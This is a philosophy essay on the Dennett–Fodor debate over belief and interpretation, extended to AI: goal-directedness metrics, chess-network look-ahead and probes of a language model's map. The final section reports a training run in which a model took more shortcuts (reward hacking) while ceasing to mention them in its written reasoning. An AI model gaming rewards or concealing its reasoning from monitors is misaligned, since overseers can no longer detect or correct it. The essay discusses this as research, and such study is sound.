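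In 1971 Dennett imagined travellers who land on a distant planet and find things that move and reproduce but are otherwise quite unlike humans. If natural selection has been at work there, the creatures will respond suitably to the more common events around them. The travellers can work out what the creatures need and start attributing beliefs and desires to them. Dennett added that believing would have no survival value unless most beliefs were true.

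The claim that natural selection favours true beliefs is doubtful. Stich had pointed out that an animal which falls ill once, and from then on believes that every similar food is poisonous, will have many false beliefs and may live longer because of them. Fodor and Lepore were willing to grant the biology, but they objected that whether selection favoured a creature's ancestors for believing truths is a question about the past. If it did, then the creature mostly believes truths, regardless of how anyone interprets it. If the argument worked, philosophers could also use the fossil record to refute scepticism. Worse, interpretivists say that strictly speaking we have no beliefs, so they can't say that true beliefs help creatures survive.

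Dennett replied that Fodor and Lepore's reasoning would also apply to centres of gravity. If someone regards these as an interpreter's device, then by that reasoning no sailboat really has a low centre of gravity, so a low centre of gravity cannot stop it from capsizing. He complained that they had forced him to choose between calling beliefs real in their sense and denying that there are any.

This refutes the claim that an interpretivist can't appeal to evolution. Fodor and Lepore had some excuse for making it, since Dennett's own sketch of interpretivism in 1987 included the words "strictly speaking, ontologically speaking, there are no such things as beliefs". But the sailboat example doesn't help Dennett answer their other point. The position of the boat's centre of gravity follows from the distribution of its mass, without anyone having to interpret anything. If beliefs are like that,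 Dennett still has to explain what role interpretation plays.

Dennett had also suggested in 1971 that beliefs are linked to truth by definition. A species could not try out a system of mostly false beliefs and then abandon it, because such a system would not deserve to be called a belief system. Fodor and Lepore replied that, if so, we may have "shmeliefs" instead. These play the same part in our lives as beliefs, feel the same and are true under the same conditions, but it is not part of their definition that most of them are true. Most of them might still be true as a law of nature, in which case it would be very hard to tell whether we had beliefs or shmeliefs. Dennett needed to show that no state could have content unless it belonged to a mostly true system, and a definition of the word "belief" cannot show that. In his reply, he does not discuss shmeliefs and remarks only that Fodor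 and Lepore had demolished a variety of views he did not hold.

Dennett made a different argument in later essays. He argued that when biologists say what an organ is for, they treat natural selection, which he called "Mother Nature", as if it had reasons. If the functions of our brains depend on interpretation, then so do the contents of our beliefs. Fodor and Lepore compared this to a fairy tale about topsoil. Suppose ecologists say that forests have the function of preventing erosion. We could add that Father Erosion wants to wash the soil away and the Tree Fairy wants to stop him, but this story can't give forests a function they would otherwise lack, or take away one they have.

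Dennett replied that he had meant to explain interpretivism and make it easier to accept, and had never offered Mother Nature as a proof. His evidence was the practice of biologists. When they say what a wing is for, they answer a "why" question by giving a reason, although no one ever had that reason in mind. Biologists who refuse to speak of such reasons can't say that eagles' wings are for flying.

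That is a fair description of what he was doing, but it does not answer the objection. A realist can accept that biologists give reasons and add that the reasons are shorthand for facts about which ancestors survived. To prove interpretation indispensable, Dennett would have to show that those facts do not determine the function, and he did argue for this when discussing frogs.

### Predicting people who reason badly

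Dennett's argument from prediction does not depend on evolution. In 1971 he wrote that we gain nothing by ascribing beliefs to a creature unless we assume that it also believes what follows from them. Otherwise we can't rule out that it will do something "utterly stupid". For example, we expect a mouse to avoid a cat because we expect it to put two beliefs together: that there is a cat to the left, and that if there is a cat to the left, it had better not go left.

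Fodor and Lepore thought that ascribing beliefs requires less rationality than Dennett claimed. Suppose people who believe that today is Sunday, and that the shop is closed if it is Sunday, conclude that the shop is closed only 87% of the time (a figure they made up). We could still predict people's behaviour quite well from their beliefs. And if people are about that rational, then an interpreter who assumes they are is relying on a truth about them, which gives no support to interpretivism.

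Dennett had allowed in 1971 that an interpreter could correct for an imperfect reasoner's particular failings, but he thought that each correction made prediction more cumbersome, until it was better to switch to the design stance. However, he refused to build an error rate into the concept of belief. If poor chess players make an average of three illegal moves a game without noticing, we don't say that they are playing a different game whose rules permit three illegal moves. The comparison is good, but it also helps Fodor and Lepore, because someone who has counted the illegal moves could predict that the next game will contain about three.

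In 1993 Dennett denied that anyone could count beliefs in this way, because the 87% figure assumes that we can find out separately whether someone has each of the three beliefs. He imagined giving people a 999-page true-false questionnaire. In 13% of the relevant cases, they tick "true" for "today is Sunday" and "if it is Sunday, the shop is closed", but "false" for "the shop is closed", and they persist even after we go over the sentences with them. Dennett argued that there could hardly be better evidence that they had not understood the sentences, and so had not believed them. He called this the Quinian circle, after the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that translators of an unknown language must avoid attributing obvious absurdities to its speakers.

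The questionnaire is a strong reason to think that we cannot identify beliefs one at a time, without assuming anything about how they fit together, but it does not show that we can never identify a mistake in reasoning. Stich gives the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who hands over the wrong change. We conclude that the boy is not yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, and we could check by asking him what a quarter is worth. Likewise, the 87% of cases that come out right on the questionnaire are evidence of what people mean by the sentences.

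Some mistakes do make us doubt the attribution. Stich describes a factory worker, Otto, whose job is to evacuate the building if a red light flashes. The light flashes and Otto does nothing. He says that he was alert, noticed the light and knew the instruction by heart, but that evacuating the building hadn't crossed his mind. We would suspect that he was lying, or had never learned the instruction. Stich explains this by saying that we compare other people with ourselves, and find it hard to attribute beliefs to someone whose mistakes we can't imagine making. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, concluded more generally that an agent needs some ability to reason but can fall well short of the ideal. This seems right. It preserves a modest form of Dennett's claim, but gives up closure, and Fodor and Lepore can still ask why this minimal rationality isn't simply a fact about the people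 who have it.

Dennett expected Fodor to propose a different check, looking for the sentences in people's belief boxes. He objected that we would need some way to tell a belief box from a store of sentences the person had merely memorised. He also objected that we would have to translate the sentences from Mentalese, and that the translator would need the assumption of rationality that looking inside was supposed to avoid. The translation problem is serious for anyone who proposes to read beliefs off the brain, but it concerns how we would find out what a sentence in the head means, and Fodor had a separate theory of what gives it that meaning.

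### Are there laws of thought that are not rational?

Fodor and Lepore also gave examples of predictions that did not seem to depend on rationality. The Moon looks larger near the horizon. Psychologists are not sure why, or whether unconscious reasoning is involved, yet we confidently predict that strangers will see it that way. A certain chess player always falls for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. Something must be wrong with the way he plans his moves, but his opponent can predict the mistake just by knowing that he reliably makes it. We can also predict that the newsboy will bring tomorrow's paper, because he intends to and people usually do what they intend. Nobody has to work out that delivering it is his best option. We usually reason in the other direction, and suppose that he has a good reason because he keeps turning up.

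Fodor and Lepore argued that in each case we rely on an intentional law, a regularity that connects one mental state with another or with behaviour. If state A reliably leads to state B, anyone who knows that a person is in A can predict B, whether or not the step is rational. Sailors predict summer winds in the same way, without knowing what causes them.

Dennett doubted that there were any such laws. Everyone who believes that five is greater than three believes that three is less than five, but only because we would not credit anyone with the first belief without the second. A real intentional law would have to be more like "everyone who wants to go to Paris thinks candy is a better Valentine's present than flowers", where there is no reason for the connection and people are just like that. He had never seen a plausible example. He assigned the Moon illusion and the knight forks to the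 design stance. The chess player has a bad method for deciding which lines of play to ignore, and the Moon illusion is probably a side effect of some feature that usually helps us see. Dennett did not think such regularities deserved to be called laws, any more than the fact that drivers need a key to start a car.

The Paris example is funny, but it sets the wrong standard. It is not true by definition that we see the Moon as larger near the horizon, and nobody would say that we ought to. The illusion lies between Dennett's two extremes, which is all Fodor and Lepore needed. The design stance may well explain the illusion, but they were asking what we need to know to predict it, and we can predict it without knowing anything about the design.

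Dennett had used a similar case. In 1971 he imagined a man whom experimenters had trained to press a button under the longer of two pictures. They then show him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal. Dennett said the reliable prediction was the intentional one, that the man will choose the line that seems longer. A defender of Dennett could say that we use the design stance to predict how the lines will look to the man and the intentional stance to predict what he will do about it. But then we predict how things seem to someone from knowledge of his quirks, without assuming that they ought to seem that way. Dennett came close to conceding this for chess, in a passage of *Brainstorms* that Stich quotes. He admitted that we predict an opponent's lapses in intentional terms, from rough generalisations about human weakness, but thought that rigorous support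 would turn these predictions into predictions from another stance.

Dennett's better point is that these regularities don't break the Quinian circle, whatever we call them. To say that the player has fallen for a fork, we must already have credited him with knowing the rules and wanting to win, and we do that because most of his moves make sense. Fodor and Lepore had anticipated the suggestion that irrational behaviour is predictable only against a rational background. They said it needed an argument, and the questionnaire is a reasonable start on one.

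Fodor and Lepore had also accused Dennett of begging the question against intentional laws, and he pleaded "nolo contendere", meaning that he did not contest the charge. He had thought the idea of such laws too obviously mistaken to need refuting. He added that people who are only explaining a view may beg the question against its rivals, as any short account of DNA does against those who believe in a special life force. That is reasonable, but then his argument from prediction won't persuade anyone who thinks there are intentional laws. Fodor and Lepore had claimed only that, for all Dennett had shown, one might as well be a realist, and they were right about that.

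### What fixes content if charity does not?

Fodor wanted a theory on which a symbol in the head gets its content from its causal links to the world. In the simplest version, a symbol means whatever causes it. Suppose horses cause a certain symbol in someone's head, but a cow on a dark night sometimes causes it too. We want to say that the symbol means "horse" and the person has mistaken a cow for a horse. But on this theory it means "horse or cow on a dark night", so the person has made no mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Fodor gave this "disjunction problem" its best-known form in 1984 and published his first solution in *Psychosemantics*.

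Fodor's solution, which he called asymmetric dependence, was that mistaken uses of a symbol depend on correct ones, but not the reverse. Cows in the dark cause the symbol only because they look like horses, so if horses stopped causing it, the cows would too. But if the person got better at recognising cows in the dark, horses would still cause the symbol. The symbol therefore means "horse". Asymmetric dependence does not require most of a person's beliefs to be true or to fit together, and in principle a symbol could have its meaning whatever else the person believed.

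Fodor's theory applies only when the organism is in the best position to perceive the thing in question. In his 1988 review, Dennett doubted that Fodor could say what that position is without saying what the organism's senses are for. Frances Egan, a philosopher at Rutgers, raised another difficulty in a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* Whenever a cow causes a symbol, so do the cow's undetached parts, and Egan thought that no existing causal or evolutionary theory could determine which of the two the symbol represents.

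Fodor accepted that, on his view, a creature's entire mental life might consist of the thought that three is a prime number. Dennett found it incredible that beliefs could be so independent of one another. He imagined installing the belief that snow is white, without any other beliefs about snow, in someone who has never heard of winter. The patient might say "snow is white" when asked, but couldn't tell snow from bubble gum, and Dennett denied that this would be a belief about snow. Most people would probably agree with him, and Fodor may be able to as well. He held that a state counts as a belief only if it has the right connections to perception, action and other mental states, and the implanted sentence has hardly any. Nor would snow reliably cause the patient's new symbol, so by Fodor's own theory it might not mean "snow".

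### The frog and the fly

A frog flicks out its tongue at passing flies, and also at other small dark things. Fodor used this example against philosophers who thought that evolution could fix the contents of mental states. We can say that the frog's detector evolved to respond to flies, or equally that it evolved to respond to "little ambient black things", since enough of those in the frog's surroundings were flies. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake only on the first description. But as Fodor put it, "Darwin doesn't care" which description we choose, because both fit the same history of eating and surviving.

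In *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, Dennett said that this was almost right. He thought that weighing benefits and drawbacks gives us good reason to speak of flies and to treat the pellet as an error, if we ignore nitpickers. But he agreed that natural selection provides no test of content that is free of interpretation, and said he had been insisting on this all along. Fodor concluded that something other than natural selection must determine what the frog's state is about, whereas Dennett concluded that there is no further fact to find once we have weighed everything about the frog and its way of life. The Granny of his title, a figure he borrowed from Fodor's writing, stands for common sense. She thinks that the frog could really have one belief even if all these considerations favoured another, which Dennett denied.

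There may be more evidence to weigh than either of them allowed. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, considered an animal that catches flies but sometimes snaps up a piece of bark in the wind. Suppose it also catches flies in several other ways and ignores bark in other situations. That is evidence that it wants flies, and so that it was wrong about the bark. We don't need to know anything about its evolution. If the animal has no other dealings with flies or bark, there may be no answer to whether it made a mistake, but Bennett thought such cases mattered little as long as we could identify errors in other cases.

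Fodor's theory seems to give an odd answer for the frog. Flies trigger the tongue only because they are small and dark, and pellets would still trigger it if the frog stopped responding to flies. The link to flies therefore depends on the link to small dark things, so on Fodor's theory the frog's state is about small dark things, and a frog with a stomach full of pellets has made no mistake. Dennett could accept all these facts about what would trigger the tongue. He would deny only that they show what the frog really believes, as he denied that any deeper fact must settle which of Ella's two interpreters was right.

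## What it takes for a neural network to have a goal

Fodor and Dennett argued about frogs and people, whose brains researchers can observe only in part. Artificial neural networks are easier to study. A network computes its output by passing numbers, called activations, through many layers of simple units, and training adjusts the connections between the units until the output is good. Unlike the chess machines of 1971, it doesn't follow rules that programmers wrote. But researchers can record every activation, change one and run the network again. They can therefore apply both tests to the same network, checking how well a goal predicts its behavior and looking inside for states that represent the goal or a plan for reaching it.

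### How much a goal helps with prediction

On Dennett's view, we are right to attribute a goal to a system if doing so helps us predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a number by comparing two predictors. One gives every available action the same probability. The other assumes that the system pursues a certain goal with a certain degree of success and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice among *n* actions, the score is the average value of

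log₂ *q*(*a*) − log₂(1/*n*)

where *a* is the action the system takes and *q*(*a*) is the probability that the second predictor gave it. The researcher tries every possible degree of success and keeps the one that predicts best, so a system can count as pursuing a goal without being very good at it. The measure is called maximum-entropy goal-directedness, entropy being a measure of randomness.

Suppose a chess program always has four moves to choose from. It plays the best one 90% of the time and the other three equally often. Someone who can only guess needs 2 bits to record each move. Someone who assumes that the program is trying to play the best move gives that move a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 1/30, and needs an average of 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂ 30, or about 0.63 bits. Assuming this goal saves about 1.37 of the 2 bits per move. Dennett counted a pattern as real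 only if it allowed this kind of saving.

The score includes only what the goal explains. If the program made the same bad move every time it went wrong, an observer who noted the frequencies could save 1.53 bits. An observer using the goal would still save only 1.37, because wanting the best move doesn't determine which mistake the program will make. The other 0.16 bits come from a regularity that is predictable without being rational, as in Fodor and Lepore's example of a player who always falls for knight forks.

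MacDermott and colleagues describe a mouse that can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. It scores about 0.28 bits out of a possible 1 (0.19 in the natural logarithms they used). A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would get the full score, since always avoiding it is as unlikely to be an accident as always reaching it, though they note that such cases could be given a minus sign. In a small simulated world, perfect behaviour scored lower when the target area was larger, because many ways of behaving will reach a large target and success is therefore weaker evidence of trying.

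The score also depends on which goals the researcher considers. If a goal can concern the system's own actions, anything that always responds to a situation in the same way gets the maximum, because it perfectly achieves the goal of doing what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues thought it would not be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from internal states. That seems too strong, because once the candidate goals and the situations are fixed, the score follows from what the system does. But someone has to choose the candidates, so the measurement still depends on an interpreter.

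### Language models that don't do their best

A system may do badly at a task because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it lacks the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They gave eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks with three to five simulated blocks, and ran each task 30 times for each number of blocks. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the readings had a random error of about 10%.

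They also tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of one block when it had nothing else to do. From those errors, they simulated the towers it would build if it used its full ability, and then calculated:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (full-ability result − random result)

For example, a model would score 0.5 if its towers averaged 16 cm, where random pairs of blocks would give 15 cm and full ability would give 17 cm. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, but even they seemed to fall somewhat short when they had to gather information. Models often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Encouraging them in the prompt helped only a little. The models date from early 2025, so the results are out of date, but researchers can apply the method to newer ones.

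The calculation assumes that a model uses its full ability when its only task is to estimate a height. If it didn't, the researchers would underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. They have to make this assumption to detect when the model isn't using its full ability on other tasks, which is roughly how Dennett thought interpretation always works.

### A chess network that looks ahead

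Good moves alone don't show that a chess program thinks ahead, since many rules of thumb together might produce the same moves. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. The network receives the current position and gives a probability for each legal move.

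The researchers chose about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. Each had a single best line, which began with Leela's move, the opponent's reply and Leela's second move. Leela has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers looked for information about Leela's second move in the activations for the square where the piece would land.

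The researchers made a small change to each position that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed position into a run on the original. When they did this in layer 10 of Leela's 15 for the landing square of its second move, Leela became much less likely to choose the correct first move. The average effect was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the landing square of the first move, no other square had a third of this effect on average.

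Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the landing square of the second move to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind in the network, was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. They also trained a probe, a simple program for reading information from the network's activations. It identified Leela's second move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random connections. A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the interventions are at least as important as the probe's accuracy.

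Later researchers found that Leela looks further ahead than this but doesn't always act on what it finds. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reported that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though this varies a lot with the position. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the winning move and the final output did not. Leela's look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the late layers usually replaced the winning move, often a sacrifice, with a quieter one. In 97% of the puzzles, Leela's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the move it had rejected. When the researchers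 adjusted the activations to weaken this preference for safety, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

An opponent could say that Leela thinks it should play safe. This would be useful, like the remark about the program that brought its queen out early, whether or not anything inside Leela expresses the rule. But it would not reveal that Leela had found the checkmate it failed to play. Another network might refuse the same sacrifice because it hadn't seen the mate, and weakening that network's preference for safety would not help. Dennett could explain the lapse from the design stance, as he did with knight forks. Still, Fodor's interest in the inner cause is useful here, because what would make the network play better depends on that cause.

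### Does Leela have sentences in its head?

Fodor required explicit representation. The state that Jenner and colleagues found fits Dennett's 1982 definition of explicit representation fairly well, because it is in a definite place, it carries information about a particular move, and other parts of the network read it.

Fodor also thought that mental representations were built like sentences. In 1988 he and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack this structure and so are unsuitable as models of the mind. As *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) explains, they held that only causal connections matter in a network, whereas symbols also have relations of structure and meaning, and operations on symbols depend on that structure.

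Fodor and Pylyshyn's main evidence was that people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A network might represent both thoughts, but it could equally well represent only one. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) gives the example of a language with only four sentences. A speaker could store them as a list and use them perfectly, but the list would not explain why everyone who speaks the language has exactly those four. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of systematic behaviour, and never denied that a network could produce such behaviour.

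*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts Kenneth Aizawa's reply that inner symbols do not provide the explanation either. A machine can have symbols for John, Mary and loving and still run a program that only ever writes "John loves Mary". If he is right, both sides need a further assumption about how the mind uses its representations.

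Meanwhile, networks have become much better at the behaviour. In the four experiments of *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), language models matched how people learn logical rules more closely than symbolic models with built-in logical concepts did. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already argued that if a network turned out to contain symbols that combine in the right way, it would be just one way of implementing a symbol system, and its internal states would be "irrelevant for psychological theory".

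Nobody has yet shown that Leela's representations of moves have this structure, but there are hints that they do. The probe first finds a move's landing square, then uses it to find the starting square, which suggests that the information has separable parts. Leela also has components that follow the movements of knights, bishops or rooks across the board. If a representation of a rook made the same contribution wherever the rook stood, it would be something like a word, but the experiments did not test for this. They also don't establish whether Leela intends the later move, predicts it or merely considers it. On Fodor's theory, that depends on the role the representation plays in the rest of the system.

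### Reading a language model's map

In "Propositional Interpretability in AI" (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and desires. He proposed "thought logging", a running record of what a system believes, wants and so on. Such a record would have to distinguish believing that a door is open from wanting it to be open, which a probe that detects only "door" and "open" cannot do.

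Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, applied Chalmers's approach to GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. It chose an optimal move 97% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 79% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door on its way, it fetched the key every time. But when there was no door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

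They then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. The best type of probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly, and on average it placed the model and the goal less than two steps from their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. Those moves may be errors about the surroundings rather than failures to pursue the goal. In the same way, Mary may still want orange juice if she walks to an empty refrigerator.

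However, the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the reconstruction did, on average, at every grid size. If the reconstruction accurately recorded what the model believed, it should have predicted the moves better than the real grid. Arghal and colleagues think the probe loses information by choosing one position for the goal when the model's representation is imprecise. Predictions improved when they allowed several candidate positions, but some improvement was to be expected, because each extra candidate gives a move another chance to count as right.

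The evidence that the map causes the moves is also weaker than it is for Leela. Arghal and colleagues found that changing a single layer at the points in the text where the probes read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they altered all the layers at once, either at the description of the grid or just before the answer. They concluded that they had not established a causal link, which Fodor's test requires.

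Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers theories of belief and desire, from those that require only dispositions to behave in certain ways to those that require inner representations. It concludes that almost all of these theories suggest that language agents (systems built around language models) can have beliefs and desires. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) appeals directly to Dennett and holds that the usefulness of describing AI systems as agents is good evidence that they are agents.

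*AI and World Models* (2026) takes the opposite view, that language models have no beliefs and that people's instinct to take the intentional stance misleads them. The warning is sensible, since people see minds in almost anything that talks. But Dennett's test was whether we can keep predicting what a system does by attributing beliefs and desires to it, and he did not recommend trusting the instinct.

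This test is harder to apply to language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the prompt can easily alter what a model seems to believe, and that a model may take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. We can find out what an actor believes by talking to him after the play, but it is less clear what would count as talking to a language model when it isn't playing a part.

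### When the written reasons disappear

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. This text could be taken for the inner sentence that Fodor was looking for, because it consists of sentences, comes before the act, and serves as input for what the model does next.

A training accident at Google is evidence against this. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly, was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the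 model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

Removing the sentences in which the model said it would take shortcuts did not make shortcuts rarer, so something else must have produced the ones it took without saying so. Fodor could accept this, because Mentalese was never supposed to be English text, and the representation that mattered might be in the activations. On that view, the written reasoning is more like a person's account of her motives than the motives themselves, and training can change the account without changing the motives. Davidson's traveller could stop mentioning her tiresome brother and still be leaving because of him. Dennett's test would not require the model to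 write anything about the shortcuts, because assuming that it wants a high score could predict them whether or not it mentions them.

Written reasoning may still affect what a model does. In the grid experiment, a probe could predict the model's next move 66% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 42% before. The Google figures don't show whether the model's words helped cause the shortcuts it mentioned. To find out, researchers could edit the reasoning before the model acts and see whether it still takes the shortcut, much as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela's activations.
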